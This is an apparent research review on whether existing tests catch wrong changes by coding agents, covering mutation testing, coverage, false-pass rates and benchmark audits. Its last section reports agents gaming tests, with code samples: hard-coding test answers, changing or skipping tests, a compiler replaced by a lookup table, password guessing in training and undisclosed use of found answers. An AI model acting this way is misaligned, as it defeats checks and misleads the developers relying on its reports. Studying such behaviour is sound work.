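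Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argued that holding suite size constant had produced some of those low correlations. The team included researchers from three of the four conflicting studies (Gopinath, Holmes and Just). One of their examples is a bug that 23 of 6,068 tests can expose. A random suite containing 10% of the tests has a 10% chance of including each of the 23, so it has about a 9% chance (0.9²³) of missing them all. The other 91% of suites find the bug, whether their mutation scores are high or low. Because so few suites miss the bug, the highest expected correlation is 0.56, even if mutants predicted detection perfectly. The observed correlation was 0.31. For 15% of all the bugs, the highest expected correlation at that suite size was below 0.1.

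That ceiling exists only when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a suite finds a particular bug. It doesn't account for the 2014 result about coverage, because that study measured the share of mutants killed. But Chen's team also objected that nobody builds a suite by drawing tests at random until there are 100 of them, and that criticism applies to both studies.

Chen and colleagues built test suites by going through existing tests one at a time in random order. For some suites they kept a test only if it ran new code, and for others only if it killed a new mutant. At equal sizes, the suites chosen for coverage found at least as many real bugs as those chosen for mutants, until there was no new code left to run. Both did better than suites chosen at random. The best method was to choose tests for coverage first and then for mutants. The researchers also took suites that found a bug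 and cut them down to the tests needed to keep the same coverage. Many of these smaller suites no longer found the bug. When they instead kept the tests needed to kill the same mutants, most of the smaller suites still found it.

None of this research gives the share of future faults that a suite will catch, which is the figure a manager would most want. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) cites a comparison in which existing human-written suites detected 17.2% of a set of real Python bugs. That is probably too low as a general estimate. Programmers usually fix the faults that tests catch before anyone records them as bugs, so a collection of recorded bugs contains mostly faults the tests missed.

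### Mutants in code review at Google

Google also uses coverage before mutants, mainly to save computing time. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company ran 500 million tests a day to check 60,000 code changes. Testing every possible mutant of its code was not feasible.

Google's system mutates only those lines in a change under review that existing tests run, since the coverage report already lists uncovered lines. It makes one mutant per line and skips lines where the author would learn nothing from a mutant, such as those that write to a log. The author and reviewer see mutants that the tests fail to catch as comments beside the code, at most seven per file. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test. The author can click "Not useful", which helps Google decide what to skip in future.

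If the fee function came up for review, the system might show that every test still passed after 20 was changed to 21 in the condition. The author would probably then add the test at 21. The system might instead show the equivalent mutant on the same line, which the author would mark as not useful. One mutant per line is usually enough because mutants on the same line mostly survive or die together, as Petrović and colleagues found.

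Google does not turn the results into a mutation score. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* calls the goal of killing every mutant "neither practical nor desirable" because some mutants lead to tests that nobody needs. A team that required agents to reach a 100% mutation score might well get many such tests.

Google's records cover almost 15 million mutants over six years. After seeing surviving mutants, the typical developer changed one block of test code before merging, while the typical developer who saw only a coverage report changed none. The more often a file had been through mutation testing, the more mutants its existing tests killed in later changes, including mutants that nobody had written a test for. Projects chose whether to take part, so more careful teams may account for some of the difference, but the researchers checked and rejected several other explanations,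 such as larger changes.

They also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed. For 70% of them, mutation testing of the faulty code would have produced a surviving mutant that the test written for the fix later killed. Existing tests already ran the code in all of these changes, so the coverage report would have shown no gap there. The 70% is close to the 73% that Just's team found in open-source programs. It is an upper limit on what the system could have prevented, because the developer would still have had to see the right mutant, take it seriously and write a test strong enough to expose the bug.

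The researchers inspected 50 of the bugs that no mutant matched. They could think of no suitable mutation operator for 23 of these, because the mistakes were in things like configuration files or protocol design. They wrote that mutation testing helps assess whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but "not whether the correct algorithm is implemented".

Teams can also run mutation testing while an agent is writing code. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a developer who ran it on recent changes throughout each session, so the agent could respond to deliberately introduced faults that the tests had missed before anyone reviewed its work.

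### Do mutants resemble agents' faults?

Nobody appears to have compared mutants directly with the faults that agents make. The large studies used bugs made by human programmers, and most of those studies predate coding agents. Tools have since planted mutants in code that agents wrote. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), for example, generated 96,790 mutants from 6,728 successful patches (sets of edits that fix a bug or add a feature). But these are standard mutants, so they don't show what mistakes agents make.

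A difference is plausible because a standard mutant changes one small thing in a correct program, while an agent's mistake may come from misunderstanding the whole request. Suppose the delivery company wants to charge 2 for every started unit of weight over 20, so that a parcel of 20.5 costs 7. An agent writes the function above, which charges 6. The tests at 10, 21 and 30 all pass, and the suite has a perfect mutation score on the five mutants. Those mutants only alter lines already in the function, so they don't reveal that it lacks a rounding step.

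Researchers have begun to build mutants that look more like an agent's mistakes. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) has a language model write wrong repairs, including some that hide a bug's symptom, fix only part of the bug, or work only for particular inputs. The mutants in *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, include features that ignore one of their settings and new code that still calls the old version. The tasks' original tests killed 1,031 of 1,688 mutants, or 61%. After the researchers added tests, the expanded suite killed 1,620, or 96%.

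These results show that plausible wrong solutions can pass the tests supplied for a new feature, but not how often an agent's own mistakes would. *LoLBench* kept a mutant only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour, so those tests could not kill any of the mutants it kept. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) likewise asks for mutants that pass a basic suite and fail a stronger hidden one. Such mutants are good for finding holes in the basic suite, but the suite's kill rate on them is zero by design. Model-written mutants may also be harder to detect than real faults, as hand-planted faults were in a 2005 study. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore judges a method of making mutants partly by the share of its mutants that are coupled to real bugs. Someone could apply the same standard to bugs that agents introduced.

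*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 82,579 correct and incorrect patches that coding agents produced for 619 tasks, and used them to measure how well generated tests tell the two apart. A follow-up study could use these patches to test whether a suite's coverage or its mutation score better predicts the share of wrong patches it rejects. To do this, it could make mutants of each correct solution and assemble many suites with different coverage and mutation scores. For each wrong patch, it could also check whether the tests that reject it kill a mutant that the other tests miss, as Just's team did for human bugs.

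The patches would have to include agents' first attempts, made before they saw any test results, because an agent's finished work usually passes the suite it was given. Someone would also have to decide which patches are wrong without relying on the suites in the study, for instance by reading the patches or running held-out tests that the agents never see. If about 70% of agents' faults were coupled to mutants, as at Google, a team could use surviving mutants to find the code that needs better tests before an agent changes it. If the figure were much lower, reviewers would still have to find many of the agents' mistakes, even when a suite had a perfect mutation score.

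## How often does a wrong change pass the existing tests?

A team that wants to merge an agent's changes without reading them needs to know the share of passing changes that are wrong. A mutation score doesn't measure this, because it describes the test suite.

### A formula for false passes

Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, d the chance that the suite catches a wrong change, and a the chance that a right change passes. (Tests sometimes reject correct work, so a can be less than 1.) A change is wrong and passes with probability p(1 − d), and is right and passes with probability (1 − p)a. So:

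share of passing changes that are wrong = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose an agent gets 30% of its changes wrong, and the existing tests catch 80% of the wrong changes and never reject a correct one. Out of 1,000 changes, 300 are wrong and 60 of those pass, along with all 700 correct ones. So 60 of the 760 passing changes, or 7.9%, are wrong. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

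| p | d | a | Changes that pass, per 1,000 | Wrong ones among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 | 760 | 60 | 7.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 1 | 715 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 550 | 60 | 10.9% |

A team with a mediocre test suite could improve the suite or switch to a more reliable agent and end up with nearly the same risk per merged change. Raising d from 0.80 to 0.95 reduces the share of wrong changes about as much as lowering p from 0.30 to 0.10. The better agent would also leave less work to redo, since 920 changes would pass instead of 715. In the last row, the tests reject 30% of right changes. They let through as many wrong changes as before but fewer right ones, so a larger share of the changes that pass are wrong.

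This trade assumes that d stays the same when the agent changes, which may not be true. Suppose that 200 of the 300 wrong changes are obviously wrong and the suite catches all of them, while the other 100 are subtly wrong and it catches 40. It then catches 240 of the 300, so d is 0.80. A better agent that no longer makes the obvious mistakes has a p of 0.10. With the old d, the formula gives 2.2% as the share of its passing changes that are wrong. But the suite still misses 60 of the 100 subtly wrong changes, so d is now 0.40 and the true share is 6.3%.

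Retries can also lower d. If an agent started afresh after every failure until something passed, all 1,000 tasks would end in a passing change and 79 of those changes would be wrong, so the share of passing changes that are wrong would stay at 7.9%. Real agents read the failure message and edit the code until the message goes away, which doesn't always fix the fault. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, describes an experiment on 449 tasks in which two older models revised their patches using feedback from generated tests. Before the revisions, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of the 229 failed held-out tests. Afterwards, 251 passed, but 64 of them failed the held-out tests. Passing patches therefore increased by 22 and false passes by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and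 13.

An agent that deliberately looked for ways around the tests would lower d further.

### How much of a change the tests run

A test can't catch a fault on a line it never runs, so coverage of the changed lines limits how high d can be. Coverage of the whole codebase is less useful, because an agent may be working in untested code.

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. To measure coverage, they took merged pull requests from projects with at least ten agent-written ones, removed any changes the agent had made to the tests, ran the project's whole test suite and recorded which of the agent's new lines ran. The existing tests ran 61.5% of those lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. They ran none of the new lines in 64.8% of the Python pull requests.

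Existing tests covered more of the new code in bug fixes than in new features. Among pull requests that also changed tests, existing tests ran 36.4% of the new lines in Python bug fixes and 18.3% in Python features. In Java they ran 74.8% and 39.7%, though those figures come from only 29 fixes and 17 features. One would expect this difference, since a bug fix usually edits code that people already use and test, while a feature adds code that did not exist when the tests were written. Error-handling code had the least coverage. Even counting the agents' own tests, 81% of the new error-handling lines in Python did not run in any test.

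As a rough illustration, suppose that faults are spread evenly over the new lines and that the tests catch 80% of the faults on lines they run. Then d would be 0.49 in the Java projects, where 61.5% of lines are covered, and 0.22 in the Python projects, where 27.0% are. If an agent gets 30% of its changes wrong, 18% of the changes that pass would be wrong in the Java projects and 25% in the Python ones, compared with 7.9% if the tests ran every line.

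Dipongkor and colleagues could build and measure only part of the collection, which came to 213 pull requests from 10 Java projects and 1,664 from 34 Python projects. The measured Java projects were small, with a median of 29,000 lines compared with 102,000 across all the Java projects, so the Java figure may not apply to large systems. The measured Python projects resembled the rest of the collection. The projects had accepted all of the measured changes, and rejected changes may have had different coverage.

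### Wrong fixes that leave old behaviour alone

When the task is to fix a bug, the existing tests will usually pass even if the agent doesn't fix it, because they passed while the bug was there. They will usually also pass if the agent leaves out new behaviour, such as the rounding step in the fee function.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure using SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Each task comes from a real fix in an open-source project. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its patch is then checked with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is solved. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they serve as the existing tests.

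*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports on an agent that failed to solve 126 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had screened. In 115 of the 126, the patch failed the tests for the fix. The paper classifies only 6 as breaking a test that had passed before the patch, and the other 5 produced no result. Each task went into one category, so some of the 115 patches may also have broken older behaviour. Even so, a team that had only the older tests would probably have accepted most of these wrong patches.

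The gap grows if nobody adds tests for the new features. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests and had ten agents work through each chain, building on their own earlier code. Held-out tests checked the code after every request, but the agents could not run them and never saw the results. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent's changes for a later request broke a test that had been passing. The broken test usually covered something the agent had built earlier in the chain.

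False passes also made later mistakes more likely. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code, and the agents repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests by the end of the chain. On average, they completed 95% of requests received one at a time but only 51% of the chains. In the formula, p therefore rises with each wrong change a team merges. If p goes from 5% to 10% while d stays at 0.80, the share of passing changes that are wrong rises from 1.0% to 2.2%.

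### When an agent's own test run passes

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, recorded about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. They noted when an agent first ran the project's tests and saw them pass, then applied the held-out tests to the patch as it stood at that moment. The held-out tests failed in about 30% of those runs.

Patches were often wrong even when the model had run the most relevant tests. In 52% of 893 cases, Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models studied, had run the file or module that would later contain the held-out tests, and 28% of those patches still failed the held-out tests. When it had run other tests from the project, 40% were wrong. Further work corrected few of the mistakes. With the simpler of the study's two agent programs, 25% to 34% of the runs that saw a pass had a patch at that point that failed the held-out tests,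 but only 2% to 6% later reached one that passed them.

The models were fairly small and ran with extended reasoning off where possible, so stronger agents may do better. Some of the failures were probably correct patches that the held-out tests rejected.

### Tests that are too weak

Held-out tests can also accept wrong patches. This matters beyond benchmarks because the developers of well-known projects wrote and relied on most of the tests in SWE-bench.

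Early estimates were modest. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of 251 patches by an agent using GPT-4 were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong. For the second figure, Wu and colleagues report that 68 of 877 passing patches failed when researchers ran all the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection. Existing tests could catch these faults, so a team that runs only the tests nearest to a change may let similar ones through. The same study also compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix on generated inputs and found suspicious differences in 260 patches. People inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

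*SWE-ABS*, from March 2026, wrote stronger tests for all of SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the agents had to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it but would have failed on a password stored as a number, because they didn't convert it to text.

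The researchers read 100 rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Off-by-one errors and other simple slips were rare. Adding tests for lines that had not run before raised the number of tasks in which the new tests rejected at least one patch only from 190 to 198. Tests written to catch plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. Harder tasks did not come with better tests. Stronger tests lowered the average score by 14.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, its more difficult successor.

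The highest estimate comes from SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,854 patches from a small model that had passed the tests. It counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the original code and the developers' fix but a different output on the patch. By that rule, 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% were undetermined.

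The rule counts only regressions, because the script has to show behaviour that the proper fix left unchanged. In one case, a patch to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored an option that had worked before. Existing tests are supposed to be best at catching such changes. The rule also misses patches that break nothing but only half fix the bug, so the true share of wrong patches could be higher than 26.1%. But two of the researchers each checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one confirmed only 10 and the other 12. If those rates held for all the patches counted as wrong, the confirmed share would be between 17% and 21%, although 15 is a very small sample.

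Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how many of the model's eight attempts passed the tests. At every level, from one pass to eight, between 19% and 36% of the passing patches were wrong. A task that an agent passes every time may be easy, or its tests may accept almost any patch. A team that delegates the tasks its agent passes most often could therefore be choosing some of the tasks with the weakest tests.

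Programming contests suggest how low the rate can go, because their problem statements specify the correct outputs exactly and experts write hidden tests to catch mistakes. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write new tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and ran them on 20,375 programs that the site had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 faulty programs (2.9%), and tests from five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). These are minimum figures, because the researchers dropped every finding they could not confirm. People wrote the programs, so the figures show how much careful testing misses but not how often agents are wrong.

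### Tests that reject correct work

Several audits in 2026 mainly found the opposite problem, tests that reject correct changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82). In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for something the description did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed immediately.

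OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were also broken. Its AI-assisted review found that tests that checked too little were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks, while engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 tasks, the main defect was a test that required something the instructions left out. Insufficient tests were the main defect in another 34. In one of those, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache (a store of recent results), so a patch passed even if its cache never saved or returned anything. Most of the other defects were in the grading software. After the repairs, the best agent solved 99.4% of the remaining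 642 tasks.

These audits differ from *SWE-ABS* and Zhang and colleagues, who found that weak tests were widespread, partly in what they counted. The audits counted tasks, each only under its main defect, while the other two studies counted patches. OpenAI also chose tasks for its first audit because a model kept failing them, and such a sample is bound to contain many tests that are too strict. Finding weak tests requires someone to look for faults in patches that passed.

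A test suite can reject correct changes and still pass wrong ones. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had at least one test that would reject a correct fix. For tasks they could repair, they added the missing requirement to the description, and the number of passing attempts rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. In one task, adding a single sentence to the description raised it from zero to seven. They found the false passes in a set where they had already removed or repaired the over-strict tasks.

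For a team, over-strict tests lower a. When a correct change fails one, the agent has to rewrite good code or edit the test, and each edited test makes the next pass harder to interpret. In research, over-strict tests make agents look less capable than they are, because a correct patch that fails a held-out test counts as a mistake. Over-strict tests probably account for part of the 30% that Yang and colleagues measured.

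In these studies, roughly 8% to 26% of the passing patches in benchmarks built from open-source projects were false passes. The studies don't give a rate for company code. Wu and colleagues declined to average such figures because the studies began with different patches and used different definitions of wrong. The benchmarks also include tests that developers wrote along with the fix, which a team delegating a new task wouldn't have yet. With existing tests alone, d should be lower and the share of false passes higher.

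### What data would settle the rate

A company could measure its own rate by drawing a random sample of agents' changes that passed the existing tests and having people judge whether each was right. If about 8% of such changes were wrong, a sample of about 315 would be enough to estimate the rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person about eight weeks.

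Judging the changes would be the difficult part. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. The company would need at least two reviewers per change, and it should report undecided cases separately rather than divide them between correct and incorrect. AI reviewers would cost less, but the models that Cuadron and Gupta tested were right only 53% of the time when asked whether finished code was correct. Generated tests could supply counterexamples for people to check. The tests would need checking too, because 140 of the 729 faults that one agent's tests appeared to reveal in the AtCoder programs were errors in the expected answers or harmless rounding differences.

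If the company sampled only changes that passed, it could estimate the false-pass rate but not p, d or a. To estimate those, it would also have to sample changes that failed, check how many were right, and save each agent's first attempt as well as its final one. Lu and colleagues report separately how often tests accept correct patches and how often they reject wrong ones, which correspond to a and d. However, they use the benchmarks' own tests to decide which patches are correct, so a wrong patch that passes those tests counts as correct.

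*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how part of this could work inside a large company. For each risky change an engineer submits, Meta's system has a language model list ways the change could go wrong. The system plants those faults in the old version of the code and writes tests that detect them, then runs the tests on the new version. If a test fails, the change has altered some behaviour, and someone can ask the engineer whether that was intended. Over about six weeks, the researchers asked 41 engineers this question. Eight confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. The other engineers needed only a few minutes to answer.

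Those eight faults do not give a rate, because Meta tested only changes it had already flagged as risky and did not separate agents' changes from people's. Running the same system on a random sample of agents' changes would give a much better estimate. Meta could also trace later bug reports and reverts to the changes that caused them. This would find faults that both reviewers and generated tests had missed, but only those that somebody eventually ran into.

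It would help to record the kind of task and how many of the changed lines the existing tests ran. If false passes were rare wherever tests ran most of the changed lines, a team could use the proportion of changed lines tested to decide which changes to merge without review. The sample should also include changes written by people. If their passing changes were wrong about as often as the agents', the tests would need improving regardless of who wrote the code.

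## Do agents satisfy tests without doing the work?

The wrong patches that *SWE-ABS* examined were mostly failed attempts at the task, with faulty logic or incomplete fixes. An agent can also make a test suite pass without attempting the task, by special-casing the tests (writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers) or by changing the tests themselves.

### Two ways to pass

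Suppose an agent has to add the delivery company's rule about started units to the fee function, and a developer has written a test that a parcel of 20.5 costs 7. The test fails because the function doesn't round the extra weight up. The agent should add the rounding, but it could write this instead:

```python
def fee(weight):
    if weight == 20.5:
        return 7
    if weight <= 20:
        return 5
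    return 5 + 2 * (weight - 20)
```

Every test now passes, and a parcel of 20.6 costs 6.2 when it should cost 7. Alternatively, the agent could leave the function alone and do one of these things to the test:

```python
# Change the expected answer to match the old code
assert fee(20.5) == 6

# Or skip the test
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="rounding rule unclear")
def test_started_unit():
    assert fee(20.5) == 7
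```

The test tool pytest lists a skipped test separately but doesn't count it as a failure, so the suite passes. Deleting the test also lets the suite pass, and the test no longer appears in the output.

Both have less obvious versions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also looks for code that reads the test file, or checks which function called it, to determine what to return. *FrogNano* (2026), about training a small coding agent, checks for changes to the settings that control which tests run.

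### Why training and searching lead to this

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a coding task is usually a copy of a codebase with a description of a problem, and an attempt scores well if it passes a set of tests.

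In training, an attempt that gets around the tests earns the same score as one that solves the task. If a model tries a hard task 100 times, solves it properly twice and gets around the tests six times, three quarters of the attempts that training reinforces are shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

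Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model earned reward in training by guessing passwords. Some tasks in which it operated a computer's screen began at a login page but supplied no password. When Anthropic built a separate test without that design fault, all its models tried to guess passwords in every attempt. An audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacks or left openings for them, and Anthropic removed these environments from future training.

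An agent that hasn't learned to take shortcuts can still get a wrong change past the tests by retrying. Suppose it keeps producing different wrong changes, and the suite has an 80% chance of catching each one. The chance that the suite catches all of the first ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so there is about an 89% chance that at least one passes. The true figure would be lower because real attempts resemble one another. The agent stops at the first change that passes and hands over a fault that the suite misses.

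*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result. Agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors, guided by a score for each program's speed in isolation. The researchers then measured the speed of a whole training job that used the program. The share of tasks with a better score but no real improvement rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

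### Tests that contradict the task

Shortcuts are hard to count in ordinary tasks because someone has to decide which passes were legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions.

The researchers started with 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A model then altered the tests, either by changing one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, or by adding an assertion that contradicted an existing one, so that the same input needed two different answers. For the repair tasks, the researchers threw out any altered test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

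Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the task.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory assertions, compared with an average of 38% across all the models for the latter. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed answer.

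Models from different developers used different methods. On the contradictory repair tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion and added a comment explaining why the old one could not be right. GPT-5 and o3 more often left the tests alone. GPT-5 once created a kind of text value that counted as equal to any other text, so one error code matched two different expected codes. Other solutions counted a test's calls to a function and returned a different answer the second time.

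Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) object in *EVILGENIE* that in many of these cases, especially those from models not made by OpenAI, the agent was correcting a wrong test. The agents had been told not to, but a developer who hadn't given that instruction might well want the correction. The objection is fair, so the rates describe what agents do when a test conflicts with their instructions, not how often they misbehave in general. Such conflicts aren't rare, however, as Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym.

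### Shortcuts on problems that agents could solve

Gabor and colleagues used 154 LiveCodeBench problems and left most of them solvable. Each agent worked for ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all four. The researchers held out 30% of the test cases, up to ten.

The tests matched the description in 145 of the problems. Among these, OpenAI's agent Codex hard-coded answers in one, Anthropic's Claude Code in three and Google's Gemini CLI in none, though Gemini changed the test script once. Claude Code also submitted 30 partial methods, such as one that searched properly for small inputs but printed 0 for all large ones because most of the large answers were 0. The researchers counted these separately because a partial method may be the best the agent could do.

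In the other nine problems, the tests contradicted the description or rejected valid answers. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its test accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1. The three agents hard-coded answers in four, three and two of these nine problems. The sample is tiny, but these rates are far higher than on the consistent problems. Codex ran on GPT-5 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4. When those models could run commands, they took shortcuts in only about 0% and 5% of Zhong and colleagues' impossible contest problems, respectively. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code a valid answer than a wrong one.

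The experiment also compared three ways of detecting shortcuts:

- **Held-out tests.** Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of them were reward hacking and three were partial methods, but the other four were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual input. Three more partial methods passed every test, held-out ones included.
- **A model as judge.** GPT-5 read the problem and the finished solution. On the consistent problems it missed no known case and raised one false alarm. On the other nine it missed two and raised two false alarms.
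- **Detection of edits to the test files.** This flagged Gemini six times. Five times it had deleted the test files after passing them, apparently to tidy up. The sixth time it had edited the test script, but its solution also passed the original script.

People reviewed only submissions that at least one of the three methods had flagged, plus a few others, so a shortcut that all three missed would probably not appear in these results.

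### Large programs and held-out tests

Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little beyond what a model judge provided. Zhao and colleagues based their whole benchmark on held-out tests because they wanted to know whether a program works, regardless of the agent's intent.

Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, which reads a common data format and takes about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and a visible suite that tests each feature by itself. The held-out suite uses the same features together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test would do all three in one query. The result is a gap:

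gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One of the databases passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. It had separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had added.

Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps.

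The most extreme case was a C compiler from Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up each test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software controlling the run kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

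Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most of the gap came from features that did not work together, as in the database. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That label seems too broad, because an agent that could not make the features work together would produce the same gap. The gap is better read as a measure of how far a visible suite overstates a program's quality.

The two experiments also drew their held-out tests differently. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same set as the visible cases, so a method that happened to fit the visible cases often fitted the held-out ones too. They could also rely on a judge, because a contest solution is short enough to read in full. Reading 50,000 lines of compiler code for shortcuts is much harder, but a held-out test that combines features runs in seconds.

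Zhao and colleagues also ran their compiler tests on the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures came from accepting programs that a C compiler should refuse, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The agents hadn't gamed anything here. Their compiler had passed a respected suite of more than 900 C programs, but all of those were valid, so the suite couldn't reveal the problem.

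### Rates in 2026

Newer models do better than the 2025 models, though most of the recent figures measure something slightly different. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives the closest comparison. On impossible coding problems, that model found a way to pass 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when its instructions warned against doing so. The older Claude Opus 4.6 found a way 45.0% of the time, or 37.5% with the warning.

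By September 2026, Anthropic was also publishing how often models tried during training to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In a large group of coding environments, Claude Mythos 5.1 did this and earned reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, a classifier flagged attempts in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Much of the low success rate may therefore come from well-protected environments, and a company's codebase may have less protection.

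In another of Anthropic's tests, the answer was already in the codebase, for example in an old change that someone had reversed. 70.1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 used such an answer without telling the user. In November, Gui found that nearly all of eight models from other developers looked for an existing fix on hard tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 essentially did not.

OpenAI reports a larger improvement. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI later expanded its caveats, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested, and wrote that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

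None of these 2026 figures counts how often agents weaken tests or special-case inputs in ordinary work.

### When changing a test is right

Counting edits to tests would not answer the question either, because many edits are correct. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026), who teaches software testing, describes a build in which an agent declared a test wrong and rewrote it seven times. He points out that a failing run proves only that something is wrong. The fault may be in the code, the test or both, or the test may never run the code it is meant to check. One of his tests was meant to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, but it never ran the two operations against each other. The agent's explanation of a failure is only an opinion, and Zilberfeld admits that he usually doesn't read it.

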